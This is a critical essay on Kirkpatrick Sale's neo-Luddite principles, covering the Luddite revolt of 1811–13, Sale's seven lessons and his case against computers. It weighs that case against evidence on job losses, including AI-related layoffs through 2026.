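# Kirkpatrick Sale's neo-Luddite principles and his case against computers

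## The Luddites, neo-Luddism and Sale's writings up to 1995

Kirkpatrick Sale (born 1937) is an American writer who became the best-known advocate of neo-Luddism in 1995. Neo-Luddism is the view that people should judge modern technologies by the harm they do to society and nature, and resist the harmful ones. The name comes from the Luddites, English textile workers who began breaking machines in 1811 to defend their trades and communities. Sale retold their revolt in his book *Rebels Against the Future* and drew seven lessons from the revolt in the American weekly *The Nation*. He used both works to argue against computers.

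Sale's opposition to machines grew out of an earlier distrust of large institutions. His book *SDS* (1973) is a history of Students for a Democratic Society, the radical student organisation of the 1960s. In *Human Scale* (1980) he argued for small, decentralised communities, and in *Dwellers in the Land* (1985) he argued that they should fit within the boundaries of natural regions. He co-founded the New York Green Party, and was a contributing editor of *The Nation* when the freelance writer Ron Chepesiuk interviewed him for the magazine *The Sun* in 1996.

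### Industrialism and the second Industrial Revolution

Sale's critique of the industrial system led him to the Luddites. In *An Interview with Kirkpatrick Sale* (Kupfer, 1996), he explained that anyone who locates the problem in that system will naturally go back to the Industrial Revolution and ask whether anybody objected at the time, as the Luddites had. He therefore had his diagnosis before he turned to their history, which matters when weighing the lessons he draws from it.

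Sale calls the problem industrialism. In a passage of the *Nation* essay that Elon University keeps in a database of predictions, he defines it as the ethos "encapsulating the values and technologies of Western civilization". He contrasts it with an "organic ethos", which would preserve the integrity and stability of living communities, with the human community inside them. Industrialism thus covers values, machines and also the corporation, which Sale calls a technological form that nineteenth-century industry created.

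In Green Left's *The short inspiring reign of King Ludd*, a socialist reviewer objected that Sale attacks industrialism and treats its capitalist setting as secondary. The distinction matters because workers could take over the factory and keep the machines if capitalism does the damage, but a change of owner would help very little if industrialism does. Sale could cite Chernobyl, a Soviet reactor, as damage done without capitalist owners. But "industrialism" is such a broad term that almost any modern misfortune can count as evidence of its harm.

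Sale calls the changes that began with the computer the second Industrial Revolution, though historians more often use the phrase for the steel, chemicals and electricity of the late nineteenth century. He told Chepesiuk that the threat goes back about five hundred years, to the scientific revolution and the European conquest of the Americas, and that the factories of the eighteenth century accelerated it. In his account, both revolutions share a "technological imperative", in which people build a thing because they can and because someone sees a profit in it, and everyone else has to adapt. One of his examples was a friend who was offered cruise control by a car salesman for an extra three hundred dollars, though he had no trouble controlling his speed with his foot. The example is weak because the friend could say no, whereas the stocking knitters of Nottingham had no choice about the machines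 that undercut them.

### The revolt of 1811–13

*The Achievements of 'General Ludd'* (*The Ecologist*, 1999) summarises Sale's account of the Luddites. On the night of 4 November 1811, a small band of men marched to the house of a master weaver, Hollingsworth, in Bulwell, north of Nottingham, forced their way in and destroyed half a dozen machines. Nottingham's stocking makers, already short of food and wages, now faced a wide frame that made shoddy cloth at six times the normal rate. For three months they went out almost nightly in the name of a mythical General Ludd. The government sent troops, and Parliament made machine-breaking a hanging offence.

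The raids then moved north. In Yorkshire the targets included shearing frames, which finished woollen cloth and did the work of four or five men. In Lancashire bands attacked ten factories in April 1812 alone. Both sides used guns. Defenders killed at least four attackers at Rawfolds mill in Yorkshire, and Luddites shot a manufacturer dead. Informers, mass arrests and hangings ended the movement by the following winter.

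By Sale's count, the Luddites destroyed at least 1,500 weaving machines and did about £100,000 of damage between November 1811 and January 1813. He counts at least 14,400 soldiers in the Luddite districts by 1 May 1812 and 24 men hanged. His figure for the army looks roughly right, since the historian Eric Hobsbawm put the force at 12,000 in *The Machine Breakers* (1952). Hobsbawm remarked that this was larger than the army Wellington took to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. That comparison tends to be exaggerated when others repeat it. In *A note about Luddism* (2004), a blogger opposed to wind farms wrote that more troops were guarding Midland factories than fighting Napoleon, which Hobsbawm did not claim.

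Sale's death toll of 24 is probably too low. He adds ten hangings in Lancashire to fourteen in Yorkshire, but the court at York also hanged three men for murdering the mill owner William Horsfall. He also dates the Yorkshire hangings inconsistently. In 1999 he placed them at the December assizes, whereas Kirkus Reviews (1995), summarising the book, gives January 1813, the correct month. "Weaving machines" is imprecise, because most of them were stocking frames, which knit. These problems don't change the story much, and Sale did not exaggerate the revolt's political reach. Green Left's reviewer found him less willing than E. P. Thompson, the historian of the English working class, to credit the Luddites with mass influence or a plan for insurrection.

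Sale's main interest in the episode was a phrase from a letter that a Mr Smith of Huddersfield received on 9 March 1812. The letter, from "Ned Ludd, Clerk", gave him until the end of the next week to take down his shearing frames, or 300 men would come and destroy them. The writer added that the Luddites would not lay down their arms until the House of Commons repealed the hanging law and passed an act against "all Machinery hurtful to Commonality". Sale calls this Luddism in a nutshell. The Luddites objected to particular machines that threatened their livelihoods and the customs of household, village and market that went with them. They cannot have hated machinery as such, he points out, because many of them worked on fairly sophisticated looms themselves.

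Sale is surely right on the narrow point, which rules out the everyday use of "Luddite" for anyone nervous of gadgets. His wider reading needs more caution. "Commonality" in the letter most naturally means the common people, and the remedy its writer wanted was an act of Parliament. Sale extends the word to society as a whole, and later neo-Luddites extend the same idea to the living world. One threatening letter from one trade is weak evidence for such broad readings. The title of Sale's book also needs explaining. Gorman (1995), reviewing it for the *Industrial Worker*, preferred "a future" to "the future", and quoted Sale to much the same effect, that the Luddites were rebelling against the future "being assigned to them by the new political economy".

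### Glendinning's manifesto

Chellis Glendinning, a psychologist in New Mexico, published a neo-Luddite programme five years before Sale's book. She had just finished a study of "technology survivors", her term for people whom asbestos, pesticides, radiation, drugs or contraceptive devices had made ill. In *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto* (1990), she generalised from their experience and set out three principles.

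1. Neo-Luddites are not against technology, which belongs to human creativity. They oppose the kinds that destroy lives and communities, and those that come from a worldview in which rationality, possessions and technical development are the keys to human progress.
2. All technologies are political. Here Glendinning follows Jerry Mander, a critic of television: people design machines to serve particular interests, so no machine is a neutral tool. Television brings entertainment into the home, and it also gives corporations a way to expand their markets and steer opinion.
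3. The personal view of technology is dangerously limited. Someone who could not live without a word processor is leaving out the workers whom electronics plants poison and the power that companies gain from their databases. A proper critique asks what is lost and who loses it, and counts other living beings among the losers.

The first of the programme's four points calls for dismantling nuclear, chemical, genetic engineering, television, electromagnetic and computer technologies. The second and third call for new technologies that are designed and understood by the people who use them, and that draw on community solar, wind and water power, organic methods and decentralised institutions. The fourth calls for a "life-enhancing worldview" to replace the mechanistic one.

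Glendinning's first principle, that neo-Luddites are not against technology, is hard to reconcile with her first demand, an end to chemical and electromagnetic technologies. Taken literally, the demand would eliminate most of modern medicine and every radio. Glendinning might answer that she had particular industries in mind, but she listed whole categories of technology and gave no criteria or exceptions.

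Sale opened *The Neo-Luddites*, a chapter of *Rebels Against the Future*, with her manifesto, which he called remarkable. He adopted her claim of descent from the original Luddites, her insistence on counting harm to the rest of nature, and her rejection of the idea that technology is neutral, which became the first of his seven lessons. His summary omits her sentence declaring that neo-Luddites are not anti-technology, and begins the first principle with what they oppose. He may have left the sentence out only for brevity, since he defends the original Luddites on the ground that they were not anti-technology either. But he also reports the list of technologies to dismantle without saying whether he would carry it out, and the reviewer for Kirkus Reviews called him "a little coy" about his remedies. The definition he gave Chepesiuk a year later makes milder demands, to assess the effects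 of technology and resist "where appropriate", but in the same answer he still described technology as the principal threat to a sane society and to the planet.

### Who counted as a neo-Luddite

Sale's chapter is mostly a survey, and it defines neo-Luddism broadly. It begins with people harmed by technology, such as asbestos victims and atomic veterans, who by his estimate had about three dozen national organisations in the United States. It then turns to citizens who fear a technology that has not harmed them, above all the antinuclear movement. He credits that movement with slowing a major technology, and thinks it did well partly because everyone could picture the worst case. Others fought single projects or products, such as the supersonic airliner, bovine growth hormone or a dam. He also includes opponents of trade agreements, such as the French farmers who blocked roads with burning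 tyres and the half a million people who demonstrated in the Indian state of Karnataka in October 1993.

The spectrum also includes saboteurs. Earth First!, a radical environmental group, spiked trees and disabled logging machinery, and its bookshop sold T-shirts reading "Ned Ludd Lives!" One estimate from 1990 put the damage from such sabotage at $20 million to $30 million a year. The philosophers and campaigners who accept the label are at the far end of the spectrum. Many of them belonged to a loose circle that the Foundation for Deep Ecology, in San Francisco, brought together in 1993, including Mander, the Indian activist Vandana Shiva and the biotechnology critic Jeremy Rifkin. The farmer and essayist Wendell Berry, who worked his land with horses and wrote with a pencil, called himself a Luddite. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology,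 also did so, but conditionally.

The survey's closest match to 1811 comes from Piparwar in eastern India. The government had forced villagers off their common land to make way for a coal mine, and one of the few jobs left to them was carrying coal in baskets to railway wagons. Late in 1990, machines replaced them. The workers and some fifteen thousand supporters stopped the loading with a sit-in. Police shot one man dead, and within two days somebody had disabled the mechanical loaders. Machine loading later resumed, and the workers did not get their jobs back.

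Sale acknowledges that he found almost no comparable resistance in the rich countries. American pressmen damaged presses at *The Washington Post* in 1975, and car workers at Lordstown, Ohio, sabotaged an automated line in 1970, but most unions bargained for compensation. The dockers' union accepted containers in return for guaranteed wages while the workforce fell by 90 per cent. This is awkward for a movement named after displaced textile workers. The historian Theodore Roszak, himself on the movement's side, similarly observes in *In Defense of the Living Earth* that the new Luddites are mainly academics and writers. Sale replies that they are "fittingly" neo-Luddites because they oppose a whole society's dependence on technology, whereas their predecessors faced particular machines.

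Sale's category of neo-Luddites is very loose. It includes Ross Perot's conservative supporters, who opposed the North American Free Trade Agreement, and Mexico's Zapatista rebels, who took up arms on the day it came into force. Most of these people never called themselves Luddites, and many wanted cheaper food or a fairer treaty more than they wanted fewer machines. In the *Nation* essay, as Elon University excerpts it, Sale suggests also including several million workers who had lost their jobs to automation or to factories abroad, along with people whom machines had merely confused or frustrated. He admits in the book that this is "not yet an ordered movement". He also quotes a Russian scholar's guess of 50 to 100 million sympathisers worldwide but declines to vouch for it. Sale documents a large amount of scattered opposition to particular technologies, but the idea that it is all directed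 at industrialism is his interpretation.

Even those who used the name disagreed about what to do. Utne Reader's *The Luddites are Back*, from March 1996, describes the plans of Scott Savage, editor of the magazine *Plain*, for a Second Luddite Congress that April. Savage wanted a "nonresistant Luddism" that would change industrial society without confrontation.

### The texts

Sale smashed a computer in public in January 1995, and the writings followed within months:

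- *Rebels Against the Future: The Luddites and Their War on the Industrial Revolution*, which Addison-Wesley published on 1 May 1995.
- The *Nation* essay of 5 June 1995, which he adapted from the book and which contains the seven lessons.
- The June 1995 interview in *Wired*, a debate with the magazine's Kevin Kelly that ended in a bet on the collapse of civilisation.
- "A Luddism for Today", an essay for Earth First!
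- A further *Nation* article on 25 September 1995, about the manifesto of the mail bomber known as the Unabomber.
- The interviews with Kupfer in the summer of 1996 and with Chepesiuk that July, the latter under the title *Man Versus Machine*.

The June essay in *The Nation* has appeared under two titles. Elon University and Saylor Academy, which both worked from copies on other websites, list it as "Lessons from the Luddites". Elon also dates it 1 January 1994, more than a year too early. *A note about Luddism* cites the issue date and the title "Setting Limits on Technology", and uses "Lessons from the Luddites" as a heading over the seven points. These are certainly the same essay. "Setting Limits on Technology" was probably the printed headline, and the other title probably spread with the online copies, but only the magazine's own page could settle it.

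## Seven lessons from the Luddites, 1995

Elon University excerpts all seven lessons from the *Nation* essay. Sale came back to several in 1996, in a speech to the Second Luddite Congress that a magazine printed under a misspelt title. Sale, in *The Lubbites*, is blunter than he was in the essay and often gives his reasons more fully. The lessons are:

1. Technologies are never neutral, and some are hurtful. In *Rebels Against the Future*, Sale's reason is that every technology comes out of a particular political system, whose goals shape how people use it and what follows.
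2. Industrialism is always a cataclysm. Its values are growth, production, speed, novelty and power, and a society that lives by them has to keep changing, at the cost of its past and of any certainty about its future.
3. "Only a people serving an apprenticeship to nature can be trusted with machines." Sale took this maxim from the English critic Herbert Read, and found the same thought in Wordsworth and the other Romantic poets of the Luddites' day. People who take the living world as their guide, he told the congress, will know which technologies to choose and build.
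4. The nation-state will always defend industrialism, so revolt is futile and reform ineffectual. His evidence from the Luddites' time is Parliament's hanging law. Sale called modern elections a charade too, and thought revolution hopeless against states that monopolise advanced weapons.
5. Resistance is still possible and necessary, if it rests on moral principle and moral revulsion. The Luddites lost, but Sale credits them with slowing the spread of machines in much of middle England and with making "the machinery question", the role of technology in society, a national issue.
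6. Politically, resisters must force the public to debate whether industrial society is viable. Few people notice its assumptions, because they have never lived under any others. Sale told Kupfer that it was like expecting fish to see that their water is polluted.
7. Philosophically, resistance needs an analysis, "an ideology perhaps", that is morally informed and widely shared. Rage and spontaneous outbursts, he told the congress, cannot defeat anything as large as industrialism.

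Only some of Sale's seven lessons come from the Luddites. The fourth and fifth rest on the events of 1811–13, and the seventh is about something Sale thinks the Luddites lacked. The third comes from a critic and some poets. The second is a claim about industrialism everywhere. Sale uses the word "always" in both the second and the fourth, but one defeated revolt at the start of the industrial age cannot support it. The lessons are better read as his own political theory, with the Luddites as its main illustration.

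In "A Luddism for Today", his essay for Earth First!, Sale reduced the seven lessons to four and added an explicit programme against anthropocentrism (putting human interests at the centre), globalism and capitalism. His opposition to capitalism partly answers the socialist objection in Green Left, though capitalism is only one of his three targets.

### The argument against neutrality

Most of Sale's case depends on the first lesson. If machines are neutral tools, the remedy for a harmful machine is a better owner or a better law, and nobody needs to resist the machine itself.

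In the chapter that The Anarchist Library reprints, Sale argues that an industrial society builds machines that suit its goals, so their fixed attributes are the product of its politics. He also argues that the machines' effects follow from those attributes, whoever is in charge. For this second point he borrows from Jerry Mander, who wrote of "an intrinsic aspect of technologies" and gave the example of a nuclear power plant run by saints. The saints might be more careful than a power company, but the plant would still be fragile, dangerous, expensive, large, centralising and bad for the environment.

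The part about effects is stronger than the part about origins and doesn't depend on it. Spent nuclear fuel is radioactive regardless of what its makers believed. Mander's view that there can be no "good" automobile is much harder to accept, because one ambulance in a village has very different effects from a million commuters' cars in a city, even though they are the same kind of machine.

The political theorist Langdon Winner had already sorted such cases more carefully in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). He begins with technologies whose design or arrangement settles a dispute in a community. In the 1880s, for example, Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on moulding machines for his reaper works in Chicago, where he was fighting the skilled moulders' union. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years, but by then he had destroyed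 the union. The machines had a political purpose, but it was McCormick's, and an owner with no union to break would have had little reason to buy them.

Winner then divides "inherently political" technologies into those that appear to require a particular political order and those that are only strongly compatible with one. 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, illustrates the first kind with the atomic bomb, which needs a centralised chain of command because of its physical nature, so even Mander's saints would have to set one up.

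4TU groups nuclear power plants with the bomb, and Winner quotes the environmentalist Denis Hayes, who thought that safe reliance on nuclear power might be possible only in a totalitarian state. Hayes's claim looks false, because France has drawn most of its electricity from reactors for decades and has remained a democracy. Reactors do favour large central organisations over small local ones. Even Sale's best example, then, is strongly compatible with central organisation but probably doesn't require it.

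Winner's account of the mechanical tomato harvester shows how much a technology's compatibility with particular social arrangements can matter. The University of California developed the machine, which cost more than $50,000 and so suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although the crop grew. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. According to two researchers whom Winner cites, nobody had planned this, which supports Sale because the harm didn't depend on anyone intending it. But the harm came through price and scale, and a cooperative of small growers might have been able to share a harvester. Winner adds that a later design change, the electronic sorter, again altered the machine's effect on wealth and power, which is hard to reconcile with Sale's view that a technology's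 attributes are "impossible to change or correct".

Kevin Kelly of *Wired* made a similar point to Sale, that nobody has to make technology centralised and brutish. In the exchange that Elon University excerpts, Sale stopped arguing about particular machines and replied that "nuggets of the contrary" would not alter the overall nature of industrial civilisation. This may be true, but it makes the first lesson much less useful. If the nature of the whole system is what matters, there is little point in examining inventions one at a time, which is what he advises in his sixth lesson.

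The Luddites' own complaints fit poorly with Sale's claim that technology is not neutral. Slow Media's *Machinery hurtful to Commonality* (2019) quotes *The Nottingham Review* of 1811 as explaining that workmen disliked certain machines "because of the use to which they were being put". The wording sounds more like a later historian's than that of an 1811 newspaper, but it fits the Nottingham knitters, who used frames themselves. Objecting to how a machine is used is close to the position that Sale rejects.

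### From non-neutrality to net harm

Even if Sale is right that no technology is neutral, it doesn't follow that any given technology does more harm than good, because a built-in bias can be a good one. Winner describes how disabled Americans campaigned in the 1970s against buses, buildings and pavements that shut them out of public life, and how designers began to rebuild these. A bus with a ramp is fairer than a bus with steps, though no more neutral. Hayes likewise thought that solar power favoured equality and freedom, and counted this as a reason to build it. Roszak took only a modest lesson from the Luddites, that industrialism is not an unmixed blessing.

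Sale has to weigh technology's benefits against its harms to get from bias to net harm, and he does this very quickly. He told Chepesiuk that whatever benefits technology may have are "greatly outweighed by the negatives". Chepesiuk objected that people whose relatives were alive because of medical technology would disagree. Sale answered that from an ecological point of view these advances had been a disaster, because longer lives in rich countries meant more consumption, lost habitat and the extinction of three or four species an hour.

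This answer depends on the unusual view that a longer human life is mainly a harm to other species. Someone who accepts that view may well agree with Sale, but most people don't accept it, and no argument about neutrality will persuade them. *Man Vs. Machine*, Reason's hostile review of his book, starts instead with the benefits to people, citing Western living standards that are "immeasurably higher" than at any time in the past. Sale can reply that the reviewer leaves out the living world, but he still needs to estimate the damage each technology does and weigh it against what people would lose without it.

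### Resistance when revolt and reform both fail

The fourth lesson is that the state makes revolt futile and reform ineffectual. This appears to rule out the fifth and sixth lessons, that people should resist and that they should do so politically.

Part of Sale's answer is moral. He told Chepesiuk that the Luddites are "models for a moral response", and a moral act can be right even if it fails. The rest depends on what he means by politics, which is making the culture of industrialism "less invisible" rather than winning elections or passing bills. That involves laying out what harm each technology does, and to whom, until even people who enjoy the gadgets have to face it. He conceded to Kupfer that environmentalists had won modest victories by working with legislatures and corporations, but called that route a dead end. A government that cancels a dam can build it later, and the campaigners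 have not changed anyone's mindset.

So the lessons are consistent if reform means bargaining within the system and resistance means changing what people believe. But a public that had turned against a technology would presumably want to ban it, tax it or stop funding it, and all of these reforms need a government. Sale never explains why the state would give way then, when it had always sided with industry before.

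Sale's own evidence also suggests that the fourth lesson is too strong. In his survey of neo-Luddites he reports victories over the supersonic airliner, the supercollider (a giant particle accelerator in Texas) and several dams, and he notes that nobody had commissioned a new American nuclear plant since 1978. Congress cut off funding for both the airliner and the accelerator, and neither project has come back. These victories show that ordinary politics can stop a particular machine, which is all the Luddites asked of Parliament. The victories did not threaten industrialism as a whole, which is the standard Sale would apply.

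### Sale's tests for an invention

Under the sixth lesson Sale lists questions that people should ask about any new machine. They include:

- What purpose does it serve?
- What problem has grown so great that it needs this solution?
- Is it, in Thoreau's phrase, only "an improved means to an unimproved end"?
- Will it concentrate power or disperse it?
- Will it encourage self-worth or discourage it?
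- Can society at large afford it?

Mills's *78 Reasonable Questions to Ask About Any Technology* is a much longer list from the same movement, and it includes questions about where a thing was made, whom it benefits and whether it could become addictive. Sale's list is easier to use, and it puts the burden of proof on the inventor, who seldom bears it. Neither list explains what to do when the answers conflict. Sale's questions also lead mostly to a yes or a no. Winner distinguishes the decision to adopt a technology from later decisions about its design, which he considers equally critical in many cases, but Sale says very little about these later decisions.

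Sale told Kupfer that a modern Luddite would have people choose technologies democratically, within their own community and natural region, on the basis of "the economic, social and environmental costs". This leaves out the benefits, which people would also have to consider to choose sensibly.

Sale gave Chepesiuk one concrete example, a community that opens a preventive medicine clinic instead of spending its resources on a CAT scanner, which builds cross-sectional pictures of the body from X-rays. The clinic does well by most of Sale's tests because it costs less to equip, doesn't depend on a few specialists, and teaches patients to look after themselves. It could easily be the better choice for a small town with a tight budget.

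But the scanner passes the test about purpose, because it can find bleeding inside the skull after an accident, which prevention can't do. The town can manage without one largely because a hospital elsewhere has one, so the example works for a single community but not if every community copies it. The decision also doesn't depend on the first lesson. Someone who believed that scanners are neutral could vote for the clinic because it would save more lives for the money, and health boards make such choices without any theory of industrialism. Sale also doesn't consider what should happen if the community studies the costs and votes for the scanner.

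He did not expect such communities to appear. He said they would need a "social-democratic control" that did not exist, and he thought high-tech civilisation would more likely destroy itself first.

### The smashed computer and the question of sabotage

Sale's best-known act of resistance took place in January 1995, at a forum organised by *Utne Reader* magazine at New York's Town Hall. He described it to Kelly in the *Wired* interview, excerpted by Elon University. He spoke to an audience of 1,500 for a minute and a half about how the technosphere, the whole system of human machines and artifacts, was destroying the biosphere. Then he took a sledgehammer to a computer, breaking the screen with one blow before turning to the keyboard. He told Kelly, "It was astonishing how good it made me feel!"

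Sale told Chepesiuk that he had wanted to make a dramatic point in a few seconds. Utne Reader called the act "strictly performance", which seems right, since no one lost a working machine they needed and no police came. Sale sought and got publicity, whereas the original Luddites wanted to stop the machines.

He rejected sabotage as a tactic in the same interview. He said he knew nobody who believed that breaking machines would slow the computerisation of the world, and he didn't think that people who shared his views approved of it. The second statement is odd, because his book counts the saboteurs of Earth First! among the neo-Luddites. It also calls the campaigns of the Sea Shepherd Conservation Society, which sank two of Iceland's four whaling ships in 1986, "perhaps the most outstanding work of this kind". His Earth First! essay allows violence a limited role. He may have adjusted his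 tone to his readers. A more charitable explanation is that sinking a whaling ship saves whales, whereas smashing one computer among millions achieves nothing.

He was firmer about violence against people. He told the Luddite Congress that killing is evil in itself, provokes the state to respond with force, and imitates the world that the killers oppose. He also claimed that the Luddites kept their neighbours' support while they attacked machines and began to lose it when they shot a manufacturer. His evidence for this is thin. By his own account, the case broke six months after the murder, when a magistrate kidnapped the mother of one of the Luddites and she talked. Information obtained that way reveals little about what the neighbours thought.

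### The Unabomber's manifesto

Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995. In 1995 he offered to stop if national publications printed his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, and the FBI asked Sale to review the manuscript. Sale's essay about it appeared on newsstands that September, just as *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* published the text. He found the manifesto "woodenly written" and badly argued, but admitted that "the Unabomber and I share a great many views".

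On 20 September, the *Los Angeles Times* published *Perspective on the Unabomber*, a shorter article whose wording matches the *Nation* essay so closely that Sale almost certainly wrote it too. The writer shares Kaczynski's belief that industrial society threatens to cause social disarray, economic collapse and environmental disaster, but not the belief that a few rebels could bring it down by killing people. He calls the reasoning behind such violence "misguided and errant", and he also urges readers to attend to the conditions that produce terrorists.

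The Nation's *April 3, 1996* (2015) reprints the passage on revolution beneath a quotation that distorts it. The quotation has Sale agreeing with Kaczynski that "revolution is necessary", but in the passage he agrees that reform is insufficient and says only that he "might even agree", in certain circumstances, about revolution. He then complains that he can't tell what sort of revolution Kaczynski wants, because the manifesto allows for a gradual and painless change of attitudes but also calls for smashing the system's remnants beyond repair. The gradual version is very close to Sale's sixth and seventh lessons.

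Other critics of industrial society held similar views. Meadows (1995), an environmental scientist and co-author of *The Limits to Growth*, called Kaczynski's method revolting and refused to read his manifesto, but still thought the system was "ripe for criticism". Sale went further and defended the manifesto's "crucial message" as the work of "a rational and serious man".

Virginia Postrel, then editor of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, attacked Sale for it in the Los Angeles Times' *Unabomber* (1995), calling Kaczynski "the violent arm of Sale's movement of resistance". She acknowledged that Sale did not defend the bomber's methods, and that agreeing with a terrorist's philosophy is not the same as endorsing terrorism, but she objected to the philosophy itself. Kaczynski dismissed scientific curiosity as absurd and looked forward to a time when few technical books survived. Postrel argued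 that anyone at war with technology ends up, like him, at war with the attempt to understand the world and improve life.

That last phrase is unfair, since Kaczynski did not belong to any movement of Sale's and Sale had condemned the killing. Her main argument is harder to dismiss. She points to the end of *Rebels Against the Future*, where Sale quotes the philosopher George Grant on the "darkness" that has come from the West's long effort to overcome chance, and explains that Grant means the triumph of the scientific mind. But that effort includes vaccines and flood warnings. Sale could reply that he calls only "some" technologies hurtful in his first lesson, but the passage from Grant makes no such exception.

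## The charges against computers and how they have fared

Sale put his main argument against computers in a footnote at the end of the chapter that The Anarchist Library reprints, after asking whether neo-Luddites can fight industrialism with its own machines. He first briefly sets aside the pollution and sweatshop labour involved in making computers, health risks to users, deskilling (replacing skilled work with work that needs less skill), job losses, and surveillance. He thinks two "fatal flaws" are worse. Computers speed up institutions that already do damage, and they come between people and nature.

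### The two fatal flaws

Sale's argument about institutions has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Large corporations and bureaucracies devised computers, and use them in the service of production, profit and power.
2. The pursuit of those goals leads to inequality, social disintegration and environmental collapse.
3. Computers make these institutions faster and more efficient every year.
4. Computers are therefore steering the world towards collapse, and doing so faster every year.

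Sale's argument depends almost entirely on the claim that production, profit and power lead to collapse, which is just his view of industrialism. Someone who thinks companies and governments do both good and harm can accept the rest of the argument and conclude only that computers speed up both the good and the harm.

Sale supported the claim with arithmetic. He told Kupfer that North America, with 5 per cent of the world's people, used 35 to 40 per cent of its resources. He reasoned that if 15 per cent of the world lived that way, they would use up 120 per cent of the resources and everyone would die. But his starting figure can only be a share of what the world consumes, and he treated it as a share of what the world has. If more people lived like Americans, total consumption would rise. It is fair to ask whether the planet could sustain that, but the answer can't be worked out from percentages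 of current consumption.

The argument is also hard to reconcile with his lesson that technology is never neutral. He condemns computers "in the hands of" large centralising institutions, which suggests that the problem is who owns them and that a computer in a village library might be harmless. Kevin Kelly targets this weakness in *Wired* when he argues that nobody has to make technology centralised. Sale answers in the footnote that the good individuals do with computers is insignificant next to what the institutions do with them. He may be right about the proportions, but the fault would then lie with the institutions rather than the computers.

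His charge that computers come between people and nature avoids this difficulty, because it applies to any user. He wrote that they do so more completely than any other technology, since they can produce substitutes for nature through biotechnology and virtual worlds. He told Chepesiuk that people relate to a Microsoft window instead of the world outside their own window. He offers little evidence that computers separate people from nature more than cities, cars or television do. Computers also let people see parts of nature that nobody could see unaided. Sale's own fear of global warming rested partly on climate models that require computers.

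He seems to have cared less about this charge in conversation. In the *Wired* interview, as excerpted by Elon University, he again offered two "moral judgments against computers", but both belong to the argument about institutions. He said that computers help "the large forces of our civilization" make money and produce things, and that those forces destroy nature faster as a result.

### Jobs

Sale wrote that American employers dismissed 6 million people between 1988 and 1993, and that most of them did not find comparable work. The figure is a poor measure of computers' effect because it combines jobs lost to automation with jobs sent abroad, and the period includes a recession. It is also less striking than it sounds, since more people lost jobs in half the time between 2023 and 2025, when unemployment was low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) counts 7.4 million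 Americans who lost jobs in those years because a workplace closed or moved, work ran short, or an employer abolished their position.

His claim about comparable work holds up better. Among displaced workers who had held their jobs for at least three years, 66 per cent were working again in January 2026, some of them part-time. Of those who had lost a full-time job and found another, about 49 per cent earned as much as before, down from 62 per cent in the previous survey. These figures suggest that little more than a quarter of long-serving displaced full-time workers had found full-time jobs that matched their old pay.

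Sale's most detailed case is the dockers' deal to accept containers in return for guaranteed wages. This is evidence about mechanisation in general rather than computers, which replaced some of the remaining crane operators only later. But it does show harm that wage figures don't measure. The union lost its power, the neighbourhoods around the hiring halls died, and union leaders acknowledged a decade later that the deal had been a mistake.

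Kelly replied in *Wired* that technology creates more jobs than it destroys. Sale answered that growth creates the jobs. He had a point, since displaced workers need somebody to spend money on their new work, and a new machine doesn't guarantee that. But his answer weakens his charge. If growth can replace the jobs that computers eliminate, lasting unemployment isn't an inherent effect of computers. Sale would say that growth is ruining the planet, but that would make his real objection environmental.

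Joel Mokyr, the economic historian who reviewed the book for Reason, conceded more to Sale than Kelly did. He could hardly think of an invention that had not made somebody worse off, and he thought it rational for the losers to resist. But he argued that the total gains to everyone else are larger. Those gains don't help a stocking knitter unless somebody shares them with him.

AI has given both sides new evidence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies blamed on AI from May 2023 to October 2026. They also estimated that construction work connected with data centres was 319,000 jobs above its trend. Kelly's supporters can't simply subtract the layoffs from the construction jobs, because the layoff count leaves out jobs that employers left unfilled, and the construction jobs end when the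 buildings are finished. A designer who loses a marketing job is also unlikely to get one wiring a data centre in Louisiana.

Still, 208,000 is small beside the 7.4 million people who lost jobs from all causes in a shorter period. Unemployment was 4 per cent in November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *November jobs report* (2026). That is a low rate, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000. Companies sometimes blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the monthly totals of cuts blamed on AI vary widely. In May 2026 employers attributed 38,579 announced cuts to AI, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, but in October they attributed only 1,265.

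The damage is clearer among particular groups. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, the Stanford economist Brynjolfsson and his co-authors Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records from the company ADP and found no economy-wide displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. It had fallen by about 11 per cent since November 2022, while employment in less exposed occupations had grown by about 10 per cent for the same age group. Employers were mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. The researchers warn that these patterns are descriptive, and the gap shrinks when they account for education, so AI may not be responsible for all of it.

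Workers who do lose their jobs to technology have a harder time than other displaced workers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, describes research by the Goldman economist Pierfrancesco Mei. People displaced from AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work and were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Mei found similar effects in records going back to 1979, where workers displaced by technology also had slower pay growth for years afterwards.

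Kelly has therefore been right so far about the total number of jobs, and Sale was right that the people harmed by the change often don't recover. Kelly could still turn out to be wrong about the total. Cameron (2026) reports in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* that Goldman's economists expect AI to displace more workers after 2027.

Deskilling has taken a form that Sale did not describe. On the docks, machines took over the difficult work and left simpler tasks for the few remaining workers. AI, by contrast, has so far favoured skilled workers. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors find that employment has fallen among young people in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, such as that in textbooks and written procedures. It has risen among experienced workers who rely on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice. But people usually acquire tacit knowledge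 in junior jobs, and employers are offering fewer of them.

### Surveillance

Sale barely argued the charge about privacy. He spent half a clause on it in the footnote. In Elon University's excerpt of his *Nation* essay, he mentions people angry at "systems that deftly invade their privacy", but only in a list of possible neo-Luddites. Chepesiuk raised privacy in the introduction to their interview, but Sale did not discuss it.

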